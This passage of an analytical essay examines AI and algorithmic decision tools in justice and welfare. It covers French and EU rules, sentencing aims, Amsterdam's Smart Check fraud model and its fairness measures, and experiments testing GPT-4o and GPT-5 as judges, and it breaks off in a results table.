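France has tried to draw these lines for its own courts. In April 2025 a working group of judges, registry staff and data scientists reported on possible uses of AI at the Cour de cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases (Cour de cassation, 2025). The court already had a tool that assigns incoming appeals to its chambers. The tool was trained on tens of thousands of filings that staff had sorted by hand over 15 years, and it picks the right chamber more than 90% of the time.

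The group examined the use of AI in research, in analysing the parties' written arguments and in drafting. It put ethical criteria ahead of technical and economic ones, and held that uses need more scrutiny the closer they come to the decision itself. It said AI should help only occasionally, and always at the judge's request and under the judge's control. The group also proposed a committee of judges, scientists and other staff to evaluate each tool throughout its life and recommend abandoning it if necessary.

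According to Meneceur, the group judged no use of decision aids acceptable. He attributes this to the need to preserve the judge's full role, avoid dependence on software and keep case law developing. He adds that a language model trained on published rulings has access only to the final text, not to the hearing or the arguments that led to it. It may also give too much weight to routine first-instance decisions because they far outnumber the landmark rulings that should count for more.

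The group did not conclude that every decision aid is unacceptable. It found that the court's specialist judges had no need for help in deciding, so it did not study such tools in depth. It did say that they would raise major ethical and legal questions, especially in a court of last resort, and suggested that perhaps no one should try to model some tasks, such as weighing values against one another. Its finding about specialist judges at a supreme court is little evidence of whether an overworked judge in a local court needs help.

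A working group that included Meneceur produced the justice ministry's strategy, *L'IA au service de la justice*, in May 2025. The strategy sets aside "predictive justice", or software that forecasts rulings, except to show its limits and combat any harm it does. It recommends a secure assistant to help all magistrates and staff with research, summaries, drafting and transcription. Specialised tools, including some that help draft decisions, would follow in 2026 and 2027. A usage charter, an AI observatory and yearly outside audits of approved products would provide oversight.

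Both groups reject advice on outcomes but are interested in help with drafting. The two may be hard to separate, because a draft ruling has to reach some result and a tired judge may find it easier to sign the draft than to rewrite it. The Cour's working group recognised that drafting tools raise more ethical questions the more they are likely to affect the decision.

### What UNESCO and the European Union require

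UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (December 2025) are similarly meant to ensure that AI strengthens justice led by humans. They address both court systems and individual judges, but are not binding. *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, lists 15 principles, including transparency, auditability and human oversight.

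The EU's AI Act is legally binding, and it sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a particular case, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. As passed in 2024, the Act requires makers of such systems to design them so that a person can understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the bodies using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

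The exceptions to the high-risk class are wide. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already completed. Another exception covers tools that detect departures from an official's usual pattern, provided they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The law therefore places lighter requirements on some tools used after an official has formed a view. The Cour de cassation's working group expects most of the uses it considered to fall outside the high-risk class. The exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people, so risk scores for individuals are more likely to stay in it.

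Most of these duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new date for the listed uses, including the administration of justice, is 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although the 2024 text required public authorities' older systems to comply by August 2030.

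Some of the Act's rules already apply in late 2026. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring and the use of profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Since August 2026 people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This helps people who use a benefits chatbot, but it doesn't help applicants when a fraud model flags them without their knowledge.

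It is less clear whether the right to an explanation already applies. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a claimant who asked for an explanation today might not get one.

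### Officials without the time or skill

One objection is that this moves the problem to officials who may be no better placed to solve it. They can be as biased as any model, and the Kentucky gap came from differences in how judges used the scores. They may also approve whatever the tool recommends when their caseload is heavy.

How much time officials have for hard cases depends partly on how managers use the time the tool saves. Suppose an officer has 40 claims to decide in a seven-hour day, or ten and a half minutes each. Software then prepares 24 simple claims so well that she needs only two minutes for each, which leaves 23 minutes for each of the 16 hard ones, more than twice what she had. But if her manager doubles the quota to 80, with the same mix, each hard claim gets about ten minutes, and she no longer has extra time to judge it. Anyone designing the procedure therefore has to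 decide the caseload as well as the software.

Skill is harder to supply. In a 2023 survey cited in UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), 44% of judicial staff used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. European law has also relaxed its requirements. Organisations once had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently and now need only take measures to support their learning, though people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Cour de cassation has about ten technical specialists of its own, but a small city's welfare office may have none and would depend on the vendor to explain the tool.

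Officials exercise judgement even under poor conditions, but not always in ways that anyone can check. Narayanan cites research on caseworkers who manipulated the information they entered so that the software would give a result they thought just. A claimant may be grateful for this, but it puts false facts in the record, and another caseworker could do the same thing out of prejudice. If caseworkers could openly override the software and had to give written reasons, they could help claimants honestly, and prejudiced decisions would be easier to catch.

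Officials therefore need time, training and support, and public bodies have to pay for them. Many public bodies won't want to, because they bought the tool to save on staff. Narayanan describes a pattern in which vendors promise full automation and, when errors appear, point to fine print that says a human must always make the final decision. An officer with no time to disagree then takes the blame for a decision she hardly made. If a public body can't afford to let her disagree, the savings it expected from the tool were not real, because they came from leaving out work that the decision required.

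## Can a public purpose be captured by a measurable target?

A target can represent a public purpose only if someone can say what the purpose is, and for some decisions the law doesn't settle this. Section 718 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2015) lists six objectives of a criminal sentence: to denounce the crime, deter the offender and others, separate offenders from society where necessary, help rehabilitate them, provide reparation for the harm done, and promote a sense of responsibility. A sentence must have "one or more" of these objectives, and the section doesn't rank them.

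### Sentencing aims without a ranking

Suppose a judge has to sentence a 19-year-old for his first burglary. She can send him to prison for a year, or give him two years of supervision with job training and regular payments to the victim. A perfect forecast puts his chance of reoffending at 45% after prison and 30% after supervision. Supervision does more to rehabilitate him and compensate the victim. Prison denounces the burglary more strongly and prevents him from burgling homes for a year. Even with a perfect forecast, the judge still has to decide how much additional denunciation would justify a 15-percentage-point higher chance of reoffending.

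According to National Magazine's *Before we automate criminal justice, we need to understand it*, Vincent Chiao, a professor at the University of Toronto, thinks the biggest difficulty with AI in criminal justice is that people either don't know what they want from the system or want several partly conflicting things and won't set priorities. Until they do, nobody can say what a sentencing tool should optimise or whether it is working. The magazine contrasts this with bail, where researchers can at least check whether a tool or a judge is better at predicting who will offend.

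A court would change the law by putting weights on the six aims, which advocates of written objectives might propose because a bail court can put weights on $W$ and $L$. The words "one or more" let a judge care most about rehabilitation when sentencing a teenager and most about denunciation when sentencing a corrupt official. Fixed weights would remove that choice, and weights that varied from case to case would need a rule that the section doesn't contain. Researchers could estimate the weights from past sentences, but judges' past preferences don't establish what they should prefer.

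Measurement still has a use. Chiao has also argued that people should compare sentencing software with existing courts, not with an ideal that no court has reached. A chapter in the same book, *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, replies that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing which ideal it is meant to approach. That seems too strong. Nobody needs a complete theory of the just sentence to see that sentences shouldn't get longer after a football team loses. And if the only difference between two training programmes is that one leads to less reoffending, that one is better for rehabilitation and no worse for anything else. A target can settle choices like these, in which no aim is sacrificed. The burglar's sentence is harder because every option sacrifices some aim.

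### Re-arrest in place of crime

Even when people agree on an aim, they may have no good measure of it. Bail tools forecast re-arrest as a proxy for crime, but uneven policing can make re-arrest rates very different from actual crime rates.

In each of two hypothetical neighbourhoods, 20 of every 100 released defendants commit a crime. The police patrol the first heavily and catch half of the offenders, but they catch only a quarter in the second. The re-arrest rates are therefore 10% and 5%. A tool that forecasts re-arrest perfectly will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although the two groups offend at the same rate. More arrest data would only make the estimate of this false difference more precise.

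The error can also grow. If the police use the scores to plan patrols, they will make more arrests in the first neighbourhood, and the next version of the tool will learn from those arrests. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) cites evidence from Los Angeles and Chicago that predictive policing models can reinforce biased enforcement in this way.

Some errors in risk scores are much easier to repair than others. In Broward County, Florida, women are significantly less likely than men with similar characteristics to be arrested for future crimes, so a tool that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Analysts can detect this error in the arrest records themselves, and New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* notes that some jurisdictions now use gender-specific assessments. When uneven policing distorts the records, correcting the scores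 requires another source, such as surveys of crimes people have suffered or committed. These surveys can give a rough crime rate for a neighbourhood, but they rarely show whether a particular defendant offended.

Public bodies often end up with a poor proxy because they choose from what they already record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the example of American health systems that predict patients' future costs to decide who should get extra care. Billing records contain costs but not need, and a sick patient who can't afford to see a doctor costs very little.

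### Who is at risk and whom help would benefit

Offices also use risk scores to give out help, although the people at highest risk may gain little from it, like the man whose risk a course would cut only from 70% to 68%. Write $Y(0)$ for whether a person has a bad outcome, such as a missed court date, without help, and $Y(1)$ for whether the same person has it with help. With $X$ for the recorded facts, an office that goes by risk helps everyone for whom

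$$E[Y(0)\mid X] > t$$

where $t$ is the threshold. An office that goes by benefit helps everyone for whom the expected improvement is large enough:

$$E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X] > t'$$

An office with a fixed number of places on a programme can give them to the people at highest risk or to the people who would benefit most. These two rules pick the same people only if the programme helps those at highest risk most. The office can't check this one person at a time, because each person either gets the help or doesn't, and it never sees both outcomes. It needs a randomised trial or a good substitute for one.

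American unemployment offices have used a system called Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services to score claimants by how long they are likely to stay on benefits. Claimants with high scores must attend training and employment services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* describes research by Black and colleagues on one state's version, which forecast better than other states' models. They found that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so better forecasts would not have sent the services to the people who gained most from them.

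In Cook County, a matrix using Public Safety Assessment scores recommended some defendants for supervised release, which in that county involved electronic monitoring. Supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more among riskier defendants, but the estimated effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or Hispanic ones. A rule that assigned supervision by estimated benefit would therefore have recommended a different mix of people. Whether this would be fairer depends partly on whether an electronic tag counts as help or as a penalty, since people under supervision can get into trouble for breaking its conditions. The researchers say the estimates can't support firm policy advice.

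The benefit rule isn't automatically the right one. An office may owe most to the people who are worst off, even if its money would achieve more elsewhere, and a forecast of what happens without help is a reasonable guide to who they are. Such forecasts are also much easier to make than estimates of benefit. They are all an office needs when its help works for everyone, because it then only has to know who will need help. A programme in Los Angeles County that predicts who will become homeless and offers them a substantial sum of money may come close to this, if the money works for nearly everyone. In other cases the office has to choose between helping the worst off and doing the most good, which is a choice about its purpose.

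### Ranking people for scarce places

The choice of measure matters more when resources are scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common ways to allocate too few places. Under strict ranking, an agency serves the highest category first, then the next, and picks at random within the category where the places run out. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed percentage of the places.

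They applied both rules to shelter figures from a large North American city, putting families ahead of single adults. Neither rule mentions refugees, but refugees in the shelters were more likely than others to belong to families. With permanent housing for 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else. An official might consider this gap of about one percentage point negligible, but someone in the shelter who isn't a refugee might notice that refugees have a 26% better chance than everyone else. If families got 70% of the places and single adults 30%, that advantage would fall to 13%.

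The same allocation can therefore meet one fairness target and fail another, depending on whether the target is a difference or a ratio. Moon and Guha suggest that people waiting for housing experience the ratio. This is plausible, but they tested it with arithmetic, not interviews. Weighted shares also mean housing some single adults before some families. If the families' need is greater, that is a worse result even though the gap is smaller.

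Neither rule changes the number of places, so nearly 8,900 people would have no permanent home whichever one the city chose. A city could exactly meet its target for sharing out places and still do very little of what a housing service is for.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had a better chance than most public bodies of getting a target right, because it stated several aims, consulted claimants and tested its model before relying on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) traces the project from 2019, when the city began designing the model, Smart Check, with earlier failures in mind, including the national childcare benefits scandal.

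In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and the applicant may wait longer for money. The Smart Check algorithm would take over the first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes internal city documents that set four aims: investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers. The city also projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

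An office could meet the first two aims by pursuing only the most blatant cases. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 applications contain serious errors, and that caseworkers flag 70 applications and are right about 35. A model that flags ten and is right about nine would cut investigations by 86% and raise the success rate from 50% to 90%, but it would miss 61 errors where the caseworkers missed 35. Missed errors can hurt claimants too, because the city may later demand the money back. Whether the fourth aim rules out such a model depends on what "better" means.

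The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the characteristics so that staff can see why an application scored highly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

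The score estimated whether an application was "investigation worthy". That label reflected an opinion about whether to look further, not a finding of fraud or error, and the city admitted that staff had interpreted it subjectively. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could learn to score foreigners as more worthy of investigation, even if their applications were no more likely to contain fraud or error.

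The city presented the plan in autumn 2021 to its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The city followed the council's advice to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate".

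This objection has some force. If 30 of 1,000 applicants are committing fraud, a model that catches 60% of them and flags only 10% of the others will flag 18 people correctly and 97 wrongly. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, and that caseworkers already screened everyone. But the council was objecting to the treatment of claimants as suspects, and a better success rate wouldn't have answered that. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council gave "valuable input" on the tool. The city followed the council's advice about which variables to use, but went ahead with the tool even though the council had advised against it.

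In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on recent applications, and staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

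To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in its training. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western files were investigation worthy, each worthy non-Western file would count as five-sixths of a file and each of the other non-Western files as one and a quarter. The weights would be reversed for the Western files. Each group would then have the equivalent of 50 worthy files and 50 others, so the model would be less likely to associate signs of a foreign background with a need for investigation.

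In testing, the reweighting almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, according to internal tests. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of a smaller group, such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports later found that the reweighting had a side effect of this sort, widening an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

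*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process, chose cases better than staff and led to fewer unnecessary investigations. It also said that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The model sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

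Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it, and has postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

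### Four ways to measure fairness

Amsterdam's figures are unusually useful because outsiders could check them. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The first model's results follow, where "blameless" means an applicant whose file did not deserve investigation.

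| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flags as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of blameless applicants | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |

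The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. Both results are correct, and a short derivation shows why they are compatible.

Let $b$ be the base rate, meaning the share of a group whose applications really are investigation worthy. Let the true positive rate, $TPR$, be the share of those applications that the model flags. Correct flags then make up $b \times TPR$ of the group. If a share $FDR$ of all flags is wrong, there are $FDR/(1-FDR)$ wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these gives wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by the blameless share, $1-b$, gives the false positive rate:

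$$FPR = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{FDR}{1-FDR} \times TPR$$

The table contains enough to recover the missing values. Wrong flags were 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the blameless ones, so the blameless were $17.68/43.88$, or about 40%, of the group, and $b$ was about 0.60. Correct flags were $53.04 - 17.68 = 35.36\%$ of the group, which makes $TPR$ about 0.59. The same steps for Dutch applicants give a $b$ of about 0.47 and a $TPR$ of about 0.44. Putting the less rounded values back into the formula returns the published rates:

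$$\text{Non-Dutch: } \frac{0.597}{0.403} \times \frac{0.333}{0.667} \times 0.592 \approx 0.44$$

$$\text{Dutch: } \frac{0.470}{0.530} \times \frac{0.396}{0.604} \times 0.444 \approx 0.26$$

Suppose the developers had made the model equally reliable for both groups, so that a third of flags were wrong and the model found half of the worthy applications in each. The last two terms would be identical, but the first would still be about 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. The model would therefore flag 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 22% of blameless Dutch ones. If the developers lowered the 37% to 22% without making flags less reliable, the model would find only 30% of the worthy non-Dutch applications, while still finding 50% of the worthy Dutch ones.

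So if the base rates differ, a model that makes any wrong flags can't have the same false discovery rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for both groups. The formula doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure must always increase it on another. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes of every kind and can narrow several gaps at once, though only a perfect model can close them all.

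More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit population, so the base rates of 60% and 47% are a poor guide to Amsterdam's applicants in general. They also depend on that label, which is subjective. If staff had wrongly given it to ten of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the true base rate for that group would be 50% and most of the difference from the Dutch group would disappear. The formula would still hold, but the conflict between the measures would partly come from past labelling mistakes.

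### Choosing a measure as a political judgement

Each measure reflects a complaint someone could reasonably make. A migrant organisation might object that investigators visit its members more often, which is a complaint about statistical parity. A Dutch applicant under investigation might object that flags on Dutch applicants are less reliable. A blameless non-Dutch applicant might say that the comparison should include only blameless people, among whom his chance of being flagged was 44% and a Dutch applicant's was 26%.

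The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so groups should bear that burden equally, and it rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. The argument is reasonable, but the chosen measure does little for blameless non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, the city would have met its target. With the base rates above, the model would still have flagged 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 28% of blameless Dutch ones, because blameless people made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

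The city could not have determined which complaint mattered most by testing the data. Someone had to decide, and in a democracy that is normally a job for elected representatives. Amsterdam's councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. She thought the city's many protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

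Huq (2019) proposes judging a criminal justice algorithm by its long-term effects on racial stratification instead of arguing over definitions. For a welfare tool, this would mean asking whether it left migrant families poorer or more distrustful of the city after several years. These effects are closer to what people care about, but a pilot lasting a few months can't measure them, and someone would still have to weigh them against money lost to wrong payments.

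### What recalibration could fix

Some of Smart Check's failure was technical and probably curable. A model trained on files of which half are investigation worthy will give scores that are far too high when few real applications are. Suppose the true share among new applicants is 7%, and that the two kinds of application otherwise look the same as in training. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Adjusting for the rarer problem gives

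$$1.27 \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

or a probability of about 9%. The city would have been investigating people with a one-in-eleven chance of a problem as if the chance were better than even. To restore a 56% chance, it would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that a higher threshold could easily have solved the problem of too many flags.

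The pilot may even understate how well the model ranked applications. An office that investigates more people normally has to include weaker cases, so its success rate should fall. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did at about the same success rate, which suggests that it might have outperformed them with a stricter threshold, though nobody tested this.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from those in the old files, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, that would be 88 women and 72 men, or 22% more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. With another year of data, de Koning's team might have found the cause and corrected it.

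Calibration makes scores match how often the label occurs, so it can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. Even if Smart Check were perfectly calibrated, its scores would only reflect how often city staff would find similar applications suspicious. The remedy is to predict a more clearly defined outcome, such as an overpayment above a stated amount that two investigators have independently confirmed. Confirming cases this way is tedious but feasible for an office.

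Adjusting the scores or using a better label could not have settled which group's complaint the city should put first, or whether it should screen every applicant for suspicion. Neither change would have helped people who never applied. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare and don't claim it. A benefits office exists to support those people too, but they appear in none of Smart Check's aims, and the four fairness measures count only applicants.

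### Evidence that would settle the question

A better trial would show whether a tool like Smart Check can meet its own targets. The city would send each application at random to the model or to a caseworker. In the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, as Lighthouse Reports notes. Investigators would not know whether the model or a caseworker had flagged a file, and they would also examine a random sample of unflagged files to check for missed errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 11% and 9%, the city would need about 7,000 applications screened by the model, more than four times as many as in the pilot.

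Testing whether the targets capture the office's purpose requires a different kind of evidence. The office could publish its objective and then, every few months, give an independent panel a random sample of decisions that claimants or officials dispute. The panel, which should include claimants, would record why each decision seemed wrong. In some cases the objective would already cover the reason, but the office would have measured it badly, for example because a file contained an old address. The office would add to the objective any reason it had missed, such as a defendant being a sole carer, which the bail court had never considered.

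If new reasons became rare after a few years, we could reasonably say that a written objective can capture that purpose well enough to use. If they kept appearing at the same rate, Hart's claim that rule-makers can't settle their aims in advance would hold in practice as well as in theory. New reasons would probably run out much sooner for a housing allowance than for criminal sentences. But even a complete list of reasons would not include the weight of each one, so the judge sentencing the young burglar would still have to decide how much denunciation should count.

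## Can judgement be learned from past decisions and legal texts?

Even if nobody can write down how much denunciation should count in a burglar's sentence, software might be able to learn it from past sentences. This is difficult because every decision combines what the judge believed about the facts with what the judge cared about, and the court file records only the result.

Take a bail judge who detains a defendant with a 30% risk of misconduct. If the judge knows the true risk, detention makes sense only if misconduct is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. But a judge who thinks the two are equally bad would also detain him after overestimating his risk at 52%. As before, let $p$ be the true risk, $L$ the cost of misconduct and $W$ the cost of needless detention. If the judge overestimates the odds of misconduct by a factor of $k$, the judge detains whenever

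$$k \times \frac{L}{W} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The decision depends only on the product on the left, which multiplies how bad the judge thinks misconduct is, relative to the other error, by the odds the judge gives it. A judge with accurate beliefs who thinks misconduct is 2.5 times as bad as the other error will therefore decide every case the same way as a judge who thinks the errors equally bad but overstates the odds 2.5 times. Better information would change the decisions of the judge who overstates the risk, but not those of the judge who cares more about public safety. Software would learn the same behaviour from either judge's files.

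### Telling mistakes from values

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a way to detect some mistakes without knowing what a judge values. As UChicago Crime Lab explains, Rambachan starts by assuming that judges pursue their own aims and predict accurately from the recorded facts and anything else they can see. He then checks whether any such judge could have made the actual decisions.

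Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge has no reason to value the liberty of two groups of defendants differently. Group A has missed court before and group B has not. The judge releases some of group A, and 45% of those released commit misconduct. The judge also detains some of group B, though outcomes for similar people released by more lenient judges show that at most 30% of those detained would have committed misconduct.

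A judge who predicted risk accurately would apply the same cut-off to both groups. Everyone released from group A would be below it, so the cut-off would have to be above 45%. Everyone detained from group B would be above it, so their average risk would also have to be above 45%. But that average is at most 30%. No values can explain both sets of decisions, so the judge must have misjudged the risk of at least one group.

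Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from this kind of test. The true share may be higher, because a judge who overstates every defendant's odds by the same factor still ranks defendants correctly and passes the test.

The test also depends on a value judgement. If group B's members faced charges involving children, a judge might reasonably want more caution with them, and the same figures would no longer prove a mistake. Before using the data to identify a judge's mistakes, the researcher must therefore decide which facts may affect how much an error matters and which may affect only the prediction.

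### What copying keeps and what it averages away

In the New York bail study, a model that copied judges reduced crime more than they did. Such a model estimates how often judges detain people with a given set of recorded facts. This averages over everything else that influenced the judges, including the stray cues represented earlier by $\varepsilon$ but also the unrecorded facts, $U$.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same record as the woman arrested for shoplifting. Twenty have a good explanation for the missed court date, and the judge releases them. The judge also releases ten of the other 80 because they look respectable, and detains the remaining 70. A model that follows the judge's usual practice for this record will detain all 100. It corrects the ten careless releases but also jails the 20 people with good explanations. The New York result suggests that ignoring irrelevant cues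 such as appearance helped more than ignoring unrecorded facts hurt, at least when success meant less crime. In an office where claimants' explanations mattered more, copying past decisions this way could make new ones worse.

A model that copies past decisions keeps any prejudice that judges share, and it also can't learn why a fact goes with a decision. Manchanda and colleagues noticed that some Harris County magistrates seemed more willing to release people whom federal immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold. After checking the case forms, the researchers concluded that the magistrates expected the federal authorities to deal with these people anyway. A program that copied the pattern would treat an immigration hold as a point in a defendant's favour, and would keep releasing these people even if the authorities stopped collecting them.

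Simple rules reproduced most of the 21 magistrates' decisions. The researchers fitted decision trees with at most five yes-or-no questions in a row, about facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations of bail. The trees matched 75% to 100% of decisions, depending on the magistrate, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers excluded decisions that no good simple model could predict, which raised the scores. Magistrates also refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all the cases, so a program that always predicted refusal would have been right that often. The stronger evidence comes from applying one magistrate's model to another's cases, where its accuracy fell substantially. Age, past warrants and certain types of charge generally mattered, but their weight varied by magistrate.

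French family courts show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 appeal rulings on whether children should live with their mother, their father or each in turn. French law lists considerations for judges but doesn't rank them, so outcomes depend heavily on the judge's discretion. Zambrano trained some models on the rulings of a single judge and one general model on the rulings of many. The best single-judge model scored 92.85% on F1, which penalises both false predictions and missed cases. The general model scored 82.63%, although it had 20 to 100 times as much data. The single-judge models did not transfer well to other judges.

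Some of that gap may have little to do with the judges. Families differ from place to place, and the share of rulings in favour of the mother was 58.7% in Bourges but 74% in Montpellier, so a model of one judge in Montpellier also learns local patterns. In addition, a language model extracted the facts of each case from the ruling, and a judge who has decided for the father may write more about the father's strengths. That could make the outcome easier to predict from the ruling than from the evidence the judge heard.

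Even so, both studies raise a problem for learning judgement from pooled files. Suppose one judge detains everyone above a 20% risk and another everyone above 50%, and they hear equal numbers of cases. In the pooled files, half of the defendants at 30% risk will have gone to jail. Neither judge thinks these cases are evenly balanced, but a model trained on the files will treat them as if they were. Its builders have to choose which judge's judgement to copy, and the files give them no basis for choosing.

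### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

Legal texts might help because they contain reasons as well as results. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago took a language model trained on a vast amount of text and tested it on cases that other researchers had given to judges.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the materials that 31 US federal judges had received in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The case was an appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the model had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. The materials included the facts, the parties' arguments, the relevant law and summaries of earlier rulings. They came in four versions because Spamann and Klöhn had varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent.

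In an experiment, the defendant's character influenced judges even though it should have been irrelevant to the legal question. Weak precedent had no detectable effect on them, according to a summary quoted in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017). GPT-4o instead followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students in the same experiment had done.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that sympathy influenced the judges than that precedent didn't. It had 31 judges, so each comparison was between groups of about 16 and 15. Groups of that size give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 90%, but they could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points. Precedent may have had a moderate influence that the experiment was too small to detect.

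The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in other attempts told it to take sympathy into account. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. This is formalism, which means deciding strictly by legal rules, whereas realism lets fairness, consequences and circumstances also shape the decision.

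### GPT-5 and the car accident

Their next experiment used a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a dispute over a car accident, which required working out which state's law governed it. Some judges were told to imagine themselves in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Others were assigned to South Dakota, which uses a looser standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska and which party was more sympathetic, for eight versions in all.

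Posner and Saran gave the same problem to GPT-5 and other models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each followed the law, as the researchers understood it:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
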